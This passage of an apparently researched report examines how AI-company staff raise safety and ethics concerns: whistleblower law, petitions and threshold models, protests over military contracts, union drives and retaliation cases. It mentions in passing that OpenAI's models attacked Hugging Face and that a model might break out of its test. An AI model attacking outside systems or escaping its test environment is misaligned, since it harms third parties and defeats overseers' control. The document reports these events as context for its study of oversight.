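The bill's standard is a "substantial and specific" danger, with no threshold of 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues say that this standard has existed in federal law for decades and that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. They say an employee who had warned a government body before the Hugging Face attack that a model might break out of its test would have had uncertain protection under existing law but a clear claim under the bill.

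Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, staff could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and could win back their jobs and double their lost pay. The bill also covers contractors and former employees, and allows six years to bring a claim.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that bills not passed by early January lapse, and that their sponsors have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats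 will control both houses.

A federal law could also weaken employees' legal protection. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a 2026 House draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws governing model development. If such a block removed California's requirement that AI companies follow their published frameworks, breaking a framework would no longer be illegal there, and employees who reported it could lose their protection unless the federal law replaced it. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, was reported in November to be reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the bill itself.

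If OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their stock-market listings, securities law will also protect employees who report that their company has misled its shareholders. A false statement about safety could count as misleading them.

### Whom can the engineer tell?

Suppose the engineer at OpenAI works in California. Her managers say that the Thursday release is lawful. She thinks it is reckless, and also that it breaks OpenAI's safety framework. Her protection depends on which of these two things she reports, and to whom:

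| She tells | "It breaks our framework" | "It's reckless, but within our rules" |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected only if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic |
| The attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | The same |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |
| A reporter | Not protected | Not protected |

The claim about the framework is much stronger. If she is right, the release is unlawful, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it has published. She doesn't have to be right, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe she is. She should find the exact sentence that requires the test and check that it belongs to the document OpenAI publishes to comply with the law, since a company can also publish voluntary policies. Anthropic, for instance, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and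 kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so violating that policy doesn't automatically break the law.

If no sentence requires the test, she has to rely on recklessness. She is probably a covered employee because she tests safeguards, but she would also need grounds to think that the model could, for example, carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack by itself. A test for cyber safeguards might give her those grounds, but a test for flattery almost certainly wouldn't, even if flattery does a lot of harm.

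An employee's easiest step is to tell her manager, which the law treats as a disclosure like any other. She would do well to put her concern in writing and name the relevant passage in the company's framework, so that nobody can later describe it as a complaint about the schedule.

She can go to **a regulator**, the attorney general, without telling her manager first. Federal trade secret law also lets her show confidential documents, in confidence, to a government official or her own lawyer to report a suspected violation. But she probably can't get a delay by Thursday. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless somebody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change anything.

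**An outside evaluator.** An evaluator may understand an OpenAI employee's concern better than any official, but it isn't a government agency and has no authority over her, so she couldn't rely on SB 53 if her managers punished her for speaking to it. This is true even if OpenAI has authorised the conversation and she isn't breaching confidentiality. The evaluator couldn't rely on SB 53 either if OpenAI ended its contract. The companies have promised to give evaluators the same access as an employee, but this doesn't protect employees who speak to evaluators unless the companies also promise not to punish them.

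If an OpenAI employee took her concerns to a reporter, the company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. If she worked in OpenAI's Dublin office, she might keep her legal protection by showing that the danger was imminent. In San Francisco, she would have to hope OpenAI thought that suing her would bring worse publicity than the story.

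## Petitions and collective refusal

The engineer with the Thursday release may have many colleagues who agree with her and not know it. Each of them sees the others working towards the launch and assumes they are content. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group privately doubt something but wrongly believe that the others accept it.

People who know that their colleagues agree with them may still say nothing, because managers can easily sideline a lone critic and a single complaint rarely achieves much. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reposts a BBC report in which a Google DeepMind employee says some colleagues were resisting the company's military work, while others thought, "it's a big company. What do you expect to change?"

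Anthropic staff had shared their fears in group chats before Jacob Coxon resigned, but few had voiced them in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist, according to The Irish Times.

A petition shows each person how many others will sign the same statement. The Center for AI Safety organised its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning that researchers and executives signed in 2023, partly to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Each expert would then know the others' views and know that the others knew hers.

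### Ten employees and one threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. His model gives each person a threshold, the number of others who have to act before she will. His best-known example was a riot, but the model works equally well for a petition.

Suppose ten employees at the engineer's company all think the launch should wait. The engineer will sign a petition even if nobody else has, so her threshold is 0. A second employee will sign once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on, up to the most cautious colleague, whose threshold is 9. After the engineer signs, the second employee does, then the third, and so on until all ten have signed.

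Now suppose the second employee has just had a bad appraisal and wants to see two names before she adds hers. The engineer signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the petition stops at one.

| | Thresholds | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the appraisal | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| After the appraisal | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

Let F(n) be the number of employees whose threshold is n or less. If n people have signed, F(n) will have signed after the next round, and the process stops when F(n) = n. Before the appraisal, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(9) = 10. After it, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so nobody signs after the engineer.

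The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten still think the launch should wait. But a manager who sees the second petition will probably conclude that only one engineer is unhappy. Having few signatures is therefore poor evidence that few people agree.

The model accounts for how many people have signed but not who they are, though a chief scientist's name may count for more than twenty junior ones. It also leaves out people who lose interest as a petition grows because they think their signatures are no longer needed. Because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, the model is better at explaining why a petition failed than at predicting whether the next one will.

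### Conditional and anonymous signing

After the appraisal, all ten employees would still be happy to sign a petition if the other nine did, but they can't reach ten signatures by signing one at a time. Conditional signing solves this. Each employee gives her name to an organiser she trusts, who keeps it secret until a deadline. If enough people have signed by then, the organiser publishes all the names at once. If not, the organiser deletes the list.

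The target can be low. In the example, three is enough, because the engineer and the two employees with thresholds of 2 would all accept a petition with three names. Once those names appear, the other seven follow one by one. A target of ten would also work, but then a single refusal would make the petition fail. The main risk is that somebody leaks the list, so staff would be unwise to keep it on company computers.

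Anonymity makes it safer to sign early. If the employee with the bad appraisal will sign anonymously after one other person has signed, the petition resumes, provided her colleagues count an anonymous signature as a full one. If they count it as half, the total is one and a half, short of the two they wanted, and the petition stops.

Organisers can make anonymous signatures more convincing by verifying that the signers work at the company. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organisers of a February 2026 open letter by Google and OpenAI staff did this. Anonymity also lets staff show how many of them support a petition at a company where few would risk signing by name. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter to Amazon's chief executive whose signers were all unnamed. But executives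 can't follow up with unnamed signers, and a respected engineer's reputation can't strengthen the petition if she signs anonymously.

### Seven protests

| Case | Who took part | Demand | Company value invoked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands of Google staff | Cancel the drone contract and never build technology for war | The motto "Don't be evil" | Google did not renew the contract and banned AI weapons work until 2025 |
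| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 staff | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | The mission | Altman returned and three of the four directors left |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Dozens of Google staff | Drop a cloud contract with Israel's government | Mostly none: protesters appealed to human rights | Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract |
| Microsoft and Israel's military, 2025 | Over 1,000 petitioners and a small group of protesters | End the contracts | Microsoft's human rights commitments | Microsoft cut some services to one unit and dismissed several protesters |
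| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff | Refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Mostly none: the letter pointed to Anthropic's limits | OpenAI and later Google made deals |
| Classified work at Google, April 2026 | Over 600 staff | Refuse all classified military work | Benefit to humanity, and Google's own past choices | Google made the deal |
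| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 staff of several companies at launch | US support for tools to control the pace of AI development | None directly | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Project Maven is the case that later campaigns cite most. The signers told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the contract would damage the company's reputation and make recruiting harder, appealing to its interests as well as its motto. About a dozen people resigned. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature Google needed to compete for classified military work, and that Google postponed the feature. Unlike signing a petition, their refusal withheld work that the company needed and couldn't easily get from anyone else.

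Google staff protesting against Project Nimbus had much less success. Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, shared with Amazon, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 protesters sat in at Google's New York office and in the California office of its cloud chief, and the company began firing people the next day. Google said they had disrupted colleagues' work, while organisers said it had also fired bystanders. That spring about 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking Google to end its military contracts, which they thought broke the company's AI Principles. In August TIME reported that staff had received no meaningful response. The letter was a better internal critique than the sit-ins and seems to have been safer to join, but it was no more effective.

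In August 2025, after Microsoft employees had been protesting for more than a year, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some storage and AI services to a military unit because it doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He credited the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft acted on one of its stated values only after journalists had supplied evidence that the protesters lacked. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

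### The Pentagon dispute

The staff letters of early 2026 arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, but Dario Amodei insisted on guardrails against lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using Claude, as The Irish Times reported. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

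During the quarrel, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get each company to give in by making it fear that the other would, and that this "strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Granovetter's problem applies here to companies instead of employees, since each company might refuse if it knew that its rivals would too.

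The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later gave a total of over 450, about half of them anonymous, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at almost a thousand. This looks like the kind of cascade Granovetter described, in which people join once enough others have. But the total would also have risen if people who were willing to sign regardless of how many others had signed heard about the letter at different times.

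The signers could show each other where staff stood but couldn't commit their chief executives. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, seemingly accepting terms Anthropic had rejected. Altman had told employees that the contract would include the limits Anthropic wanted. After a backlash from OpenAI's researchers, he apologised and called his actions "opportunistic and sloppy". In March, employees of the rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

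More than 100 of Google's AI staff had also written to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same limits. He was a sensible choice because he had publicly criticised mass surveillance. In April, DeepMind staff co-ordinated a letter asking Pichai to go further and refuse every classified contract. When it had more than 560 signatures, about two-thirds of those people had signed by name, and more than 18 were senior staff, including directors and vice-presidents. Two-fifths of the signers worked on AI, and about as many worked in the cloud business that would supply the service.

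The signers argued for a complete refusal because Google can't monitor what happens on a classified network, so harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Before the end of the month, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

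The terms seem to confirm the signers' worry. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report that the agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's decisions. Google therefore got wording close to what staff had asked for in February, but nobody at the company can enforce it.

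### The staff who defeated a board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed a non-profit whose duty was to its mission, not to investors. That weekend, staff drafted a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

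The letter took the form of an internal critique. The signers accused the directors of undermining the mission, and complained that the board had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with it. The directors had a respectable argument from the same mission statement. A charity that exists to make sure AI benefits humanity might well prefer closing its company to running it badly, though the remark would sound absurd from an ordinary company's board.

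Staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some employees later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign. The risk in the threshold model is reversed here, because once 600 of 770 people have signed, refusing is riskier than signing. The last hundred signatures are therefore weak evidence of what the signers thought.

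It isn't clear that the board was defending the mission when it dismissed Altman. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would have made it hard for the board to guard the mission. The directors told staff hardly any of this at the time, so employees couldn't have decided the matter on its merits that weekend.

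The 2023 letter from OpenAI staff was the most effective staff protest in the AI industry's history. Nearly all employees threatened to leave and had other jobs available, so the board reversed its firing of Sam Altman within days. Most of the directors also lost their seats on the board, the only body that could overrule him. Effective dissent doesn't always serve a company's mission, and the fact that staff won their biggest victory on behalf of a popular chief executive is a reason to doubt that staff power will make AI companies more careful. A future board that wants to stop a release will have to consider whether staff would accept the decision.

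### The petition that chief executives liked

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down now. They included Amodei, other leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

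A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. The website listed famous names first, so nervous junior employees could see at once that their chief scientist or even their chief executive had signed. Under a quarter of the signers were anonymous, compared with about a third for the April letter at Google and half for the February one. People probably felt safer signing something their employers liked, although the three letters drew on different workforces.

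The letter's careful wording also helped. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz praises the organisers for separating preparation from action, writing "pace" instead of "pause", and leaving out how bad the worst outcomes might be. This allowed people who disagree about nearly everything else to sign. Leo Szilard similarly softened his 1945 petition to the president and gained a few signatures.

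Even so, most employees didn't sign. Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. The estimates are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. If Anthropic's staff felt pressure to please their chief executive by signing, about nine in ten had resisted it or hadn't heard about the petition.

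Most signers weren't dissenting. An Anthropic employee who signed, for example, was publicly agreeing with her employer. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance. The companies could also easily welcome the petition because it asked somebody else to act. Google didn't endorse it and said only that the company was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. But Google employees who signed were hardly defying their employer, since senior DeepMind managers had signed too.

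A petition can make later dissent easier even if signing it isn't an act of dissent. Coxon signed this one under his own name and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch, who all voiced their fears publicly in the week he left, had also signed it. The list may have shown them how many others shared their concerns, but people willing to sign a public statement in July were also the most likely to speak out in September, so their signatures don't show that the petition made the difference. Staff did gain a text to cite. An OpenAI employee who wants to know what the company is doing to make a slowdown possible can start with its published reply.

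### Organisations that stay

The organisers of each new petition have to find willing colleagues again. In September 2026 some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A permanent organisation can keep a record of who signed last time, hold conditional pledges, and notice when a company quietly breaks a promise.

Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It began as an informal side project. Mishkin had already left OpenAI, so the company couldn't dismiss her for organising. Former employees are therefore well placed to be the first to organise. The coalition's weakness is that no company has a legal duty to deal with it.

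A recognised trade union would have such a standing, and staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the drive began in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), quoted in Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*, called the drive an attempt to hold Google "to its own ethical standards".

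The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the old pledge. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. In spring 2026, 98 per cent of voting CWU members at DeepMind backed the bid to unionise. The result is weak evidence of what other staff think, and the company pointed out to Fortune (2026) that employees in general had not voted.

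In May, DeepMind declined to recognise the CWU and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks, staff felt that managers were not taking their demands seriously. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. DeepMind says that it has listened to staff who want a union and staff who don't, and has acted in good faith throughout.

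*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account from 1 December, says the unions would represent about 1,200 staff and will win if more people vote yes than no. A secret ballot avoids the threshold problem, because nobody has to go first and managers can't see how anyone voted. The difficulty is getting to a ballot. An agreement that lets another union, Prospect, meet about 7,000 Google employees in Britain doesn't cover DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

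Winning might not give the organisers what they most want, which is a say over the contracts the company takes. DeepMind argues that staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law mostly supports DeepMind, since the statutory procedure obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes this limit but suggests that a union could still embarrass Google.

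Of the demands staff might make, an individual right to refuse may have the best legal prospects. In 1977 the BBC's technicians threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute, so the union had no legal protection. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. The House of Lords later warned that unions can't turn any political demand into an employment dispute by phrasing it as a request for a contract term. But a researcher who doesn't want to work on targeting systems at least has a complaint about her own job.

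DeepMind staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to greatly improve products such as Gemini. Managers might take months to notice a strike, and might find it hard to prove because research often goes slowly anyway. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who supported the union, tried something similar by herself. The day after Google announced its classified contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October.

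How much a collective refusal would hurt Google depends on whether it could replace the people involved. Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind's researchers are scarce and that the company fears losing them. A current employee was less sure, telling the BBC that there was "a pipeline of people" early in their careers who could take over. Both may be right, since a company that can easily manage losing a few dozen researchers a year over matters of conscience might still be unable to cope if several hundred stopped work in the same week.

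### Whether staff have any mandate

Critics say that if a few hundred Google employees can stop the Pentagon from using a technology, they are making defence policy without having to answer for the results. Voters choose the governments that decide what armies may do, but nobody elected Google's staff, who are well paid, mostly work in a few rich cities, and in DeepMind's case often aren't American citizens. Altman made a related complaint about Anthropic, saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power. Demis Hassabis's view that technology companies have a duty to help their country defend itself also supports this criticism.

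The signers can reply that they are asking their employer to turn down a customer, as companies often do, and reminding it that it once promised to, rather than setting policy. An elected government is entitled to decide what its army does, but it has no general claim on any particular engineer's labour. The government also had plenty of other suppliers. Mint lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies with comparable agreements. Staff who aren't American have less reason to defer to the policy Google wants them to serve, because they had no vote on it.

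This reply works better for a single company than for a whole industry. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted rival companies to refuse together. If every company able to build frontier models had done so, the government would have had no other supplier, which would have come close to a veto. Congress could still have responded democratically by passing a law setting out what the military may use AI for and what companies must supply. Staff who defied such a law would need a much stronger justification than a company's AI Principles, whereas in 2026 they were opposing a purchasing department's contract terms.

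The objection also applies more strongly to some demands than to others. A researcher who asks not to work on weapons herself isn't deciding anything for the public, but a union that wants Google to withdraw its AI from two countries' armed forces is trying to influence a war, and should expect people to ask whom it speaks for. The objection mostly doesn't apply to "Pacing the Frontier", because its signers asked an elected government to act. But it is the petitions against a company's own contracts that show whether the company will give up money for a value it has published.

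## How dissent is deterred and punished

A company can punish an employee for objecting, or for something else she did while objecting. Often it doesn't need to punish anyone, because employees have already decided to keep quiet.

Suppose the engineer tells her managers that the Thursday release conflicts with the company's mission, and they take her off the next model for saying so. This is retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern. If she posts confidential test results online and the company fires her for it, the company is disciplining her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and many people who share her worry would still call that fair. If she never mentions the test because she remembers what happened to a colleague, she is silencing herself.

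Cases are harder to judge when an employee has both criticised the company and broken a rule. An engineer may, for example, object loudly and also send a confidential document to an outside researcher. The company can truthfully say that she broke a rule, and she may be able to say truthfully that colleagues broke it and kept their jobs. Nobody can directly observe whether the company would have dismissed her for the same breach if she had never criticised it, so people have to infer this from evidence such as how it treated other employees.

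### What employees keep to themselves

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four (85 per cent) recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They most often kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or manager and about problems in how the organisation worked. About 30 per cent said they had feared being labelled a complainer or troublemaker, and nearly as many feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought speaking up would be useless. Slightly fewer mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion.

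Forty people's memories are not enough to show how common silence is at an AI company. But the order of the reasons they gave suggests that a company could stop retaliating altogether and still hear little from its staff, because many worry about what their colleagues will think.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind this in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which combines four studies. They began with 190 interviews at a large technology company, then used written answers and surveys from other working adults to test what they had found. They identified five unspoken rules:

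- A suggestion for change will offend the boss, who probably designed or approves of the present arrangement.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

People who believed these rules more strongly reported keeping quiet more often, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for personality and how open their managers were. Some may have adopted the beliefs afterwards to excuse their silence. But people seem to bring the rules from earlier jobs, so they may keep quiet even under a manager who has never punished anyone.

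The rule about data is especially harmful in safety work. The GPT-4o testers and the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring would have said nothing if they had followed that rule.

In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, about software engineers' ethical concerns. The concerns included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising, and ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. The engineers could identify problems but often lacked the power to do anything about them. Insecure finances or immigration status held some of them back, as did their employers' incentives. Staff at frontier AI companies are better paid than most of these engineers and can find other work more easily. But a researcher whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country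 if she loses her job.

### Ways to make objecting costly

Dismissal is the most visible penalty, and companies almost always give a reason other than dissent. Google, for example, said that the Project Nimbus protesters had disrupted colleagues' work. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account, in which OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing a memo with the board after a major security incident. He had written the memo about what he considered OpenAI's terrible security. He says the company then searched for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a document that contained nothing confidential. OpenAI has said that his security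 concerns didn't lead to his dismissal.

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. An accusation unrelated to the dispute is particularly hard for outsiders to assess, because the evidence on both sides is private.

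Restricting access to information is much less visible. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun limiting knowledge of some new projects to the people working on them, mainly out of fear of foreign spying. That is a good reason, but the limits also prevent other staff from objecting to models they don't know about. A manager can withhold information from a single critic by no longer inviting her to meetings, and she would struggle to prove why.

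Companies also have to review their researchers' papers before publication, if only to protect trade secrets. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 and wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become increasingly restrictive. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on research into the risks, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

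Tom Cunningham, an economist, complained in a farewell message that his OpenAI team was turning into a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to a WIRED report described by Windows Central. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied roughly that a company that releases AI has to act on the problems as well as study them. His reply doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI was holding back unwelcome findings. All three critics had left or were leaving, so their accounts may be out of date, but current staff would take a risk by correcting them.

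Breaking up a team removes a critic's allies. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Fortune (2024) asked whether the company was gradually hollowing out its safety team, since Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and William Saunders had already left. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and it disbanded Brundage's team when he left. A safety team gives its members a manager who can take an objection further and colleagues who will sign it. After a company spreads them across product groups, each may be the only person in their group with that concern. Companies reply that this puts safety staff closer to the decisions, and sometimes it does. Lists of departures are weak evidence by themselves, because AI researchers change jobs often. A fair comparison would include departures from other teams.

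Unclear rules may deter people the most, even if the company doesn't intend them to. Cautious employees stay well away from anything that might be forbidden. Everyone else will probably break a rule at some point, which lets the company choose whom to punish.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with outside academics. The paper argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb biases from unchecked text, and can mislead people by producing fluent language without understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

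Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper and how. Otherwise, she said, she would work out a leaving date with her managers. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about it because they changed nothing. On 2 December a manager wrote that Google couldn't meet the conditions and accepted her resignation. Google made it effective immediately because parts of the group email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

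Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Gebru said that she had only offered to discuss a departure date and that Google had fired her. Both accounts partly fit the emails, but Google chose the timing and cited her criticism of the company as the reason.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, defended the decision, writing that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that its authors had submitted it for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at the last minute. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. If they were right, Google enforced the two-week rule against a paper that criticised one of its important technologies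 after letting other late papers through. Google could reply that such a paper deserved a closer look, but that would mean the rule wasn't the real reason for the decision.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, but did not concede that the company had treated Gebru wrongly. Reuters reported later that December that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had, in at least three cases, asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light.

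In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too. It said she had moved confidential documents out of the company, while the press reported that she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true. An employee who thinks her company has wronged a colleague needs documents to prove it, and collecting them may be the clearest breach of the rules in the dispute.

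### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI could put pressure on critics after they had left. Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms, which worked like this:

1. An employee earned a stake in the company over several years, and it might be worth more than all her salary.
2. When she left, OpenAI told her that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the part she had already earned.
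3. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and a promise not to reveal that the agreement existed.
4. If she refused to sign, or signed and then broke the promise, she could lose the stake.

The ban on mentioning the agreement did the most to mislead outsiders. They might reasonably have taken it as a good sign that people were leaving OpenAI without complaint, since they couldn't know that those people had been paid to say nothing. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was therefore valuable mostly because it left him free to describe the terms.

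Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. The power could still have deterred people without being used, because OpenAI would have had no reason to take shares from anyone who complied.

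Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In July, after anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked whether those agreements had kept staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Schatz, the senators also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

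In a later letter, Warren and Trahan pressed Altman about whistleblowers and the same agreements. By then he had announced that OpenAI had removed the ban on criticism and its power to cancel earned shares, according to an article reposted by CapEdge.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had forbidden criticism of the company, and said that their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission. Anthropic let people who had signed one disclose it and raise safety concerns. He said the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, after OpenAI's terms became public but before its own did. A scandal at one company may therefore be enough to improve the contracts at another, though a company gives up much less by withdrawing a contract term than by postponing a model.

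### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI and had all publicly expressed alarm about AI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

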